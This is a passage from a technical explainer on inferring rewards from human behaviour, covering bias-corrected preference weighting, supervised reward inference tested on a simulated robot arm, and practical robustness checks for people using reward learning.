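For example, suppose three in four people prefer a biased answer to the correct one. An ordinary model with σ = 1 gives the correct answer a reward 1.1 lower than the biased one. Now let k = 10 and t = 0.5, and suppose the detector gives D = 0.9 for the biased choices and 0.1 for the correct ones. The coefficients become 0.02 and 0.98, and the correct answer's reward is 3.6 higher. But if the detector reverses the two values, the correct answer's reward is 5.8 lower, which is far worse than with no correction.

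Horter and colleagues tested the method on 205 questions covering 8 biases and on 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They simulated the feedback, usually with three biased preferences for each correct one. The resulting language models chose biased answers less often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The detector got some biases backwards, so they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify these and reversed its output for them.

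The method keeps the logistic formula but replaces the single σ with a coefficient that depends on which answer the person chose. The probabilities of the two possible answers therefore no longer add up to one, so the method is better understood as a way to weight evidence than as a model of how people choose. Someone else must also decide which preferences are biased, which is easier for a question about probability than for a matter of taste.

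### Learning the map from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, infer rewards without a choice model. They collect behaviour on many tasks with known rewards and train a neural network to predict the reward of any state from the behaviour. For a new task, the network receives only the behaviour. The method replaces the assumption of Gumbel shocks with the assumption that people behave in the new task as they did in the training tasks, including any biases.

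Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward converges to the probability-weighted average of all rewards consistent with the behaviour. A robot that maximizes this average does as well as the behaviour allows.

In one test of the method on a simulated robot arm, the demonstrations showed the arm only gesturing towards the place where an object should go, never touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

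The next table shows how much data this takes when the demonstrations are especially misleading, with the arm circling a point away from the goal. A score of 1 means the robot reaches the goal, and 0 means it gets no closer.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching for a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
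| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The network also matched or beat an earlier method in a grid-world test designed for that method, which first learns a model of the demonstrator. The network's failures usually occurred because the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go. The robot then sometimes found places where the predicted reward was too high.

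This is probably the best remedy when known rewards are easy to obtain, as in a simulator. It is much harder to apply to what people want from their lives or from an assistant, because nobody has a list of correct rewards to train on. Programmed rules generated all the robot-arm demonstrations, so the experiments do not show that people's biases carry over from one task to another.

### Checks for users of reward learning

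The most informative check is a simulation with a known reward. The user picks a plausible reward function, generates demonstrations from several kinds of demonstrator, and runs the usual learning method on each. Some demonstrators should have the other kind of future values, and others correlated shocks, repeated mistakes or a slightly different discount factor. For each one, the user should record the STARC error and also how much true reward a robot loses by following the learned reward, because a STARC error of 0.5 may or may not change the best action.

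On the real data, the user can re-estimate the reward with the rationality coefficient halved and doubled. If the recommended actions change, the data are too few to overcome the prior, or a restriction on the reward function is partly determining the recommendations. Small changes to the discount factor and the transition probabilities are worth testing in the same way. If they also change the recommended actions, a reward function with fewer parameters or a convention that keeps the terms in h small may help.

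It is also worth checking whether the demonstrator takes the best action most often, since this condition protects the Boltzmann model. The user can have her perform a few tasks where the right action is beyond dispute, or ask her to review her most frequent choices. Errors she repeats in the same state matter more than a high overall error rate, because a learner will mistake a consistent error for a preference.

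Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong list of the demonstrator's options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward learning. The earlier check of merging near-duplicates also applies here, and the user can try removing options that the demonstrator may not have known about.

Finally, a robot that will work in a new environment needs to be tested there first. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard demonstrator models guarantees the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change, even if the model is exactly right. Comparing a few demonstrations from the new environment with the learned reward's predictions would reveal many of these failures.
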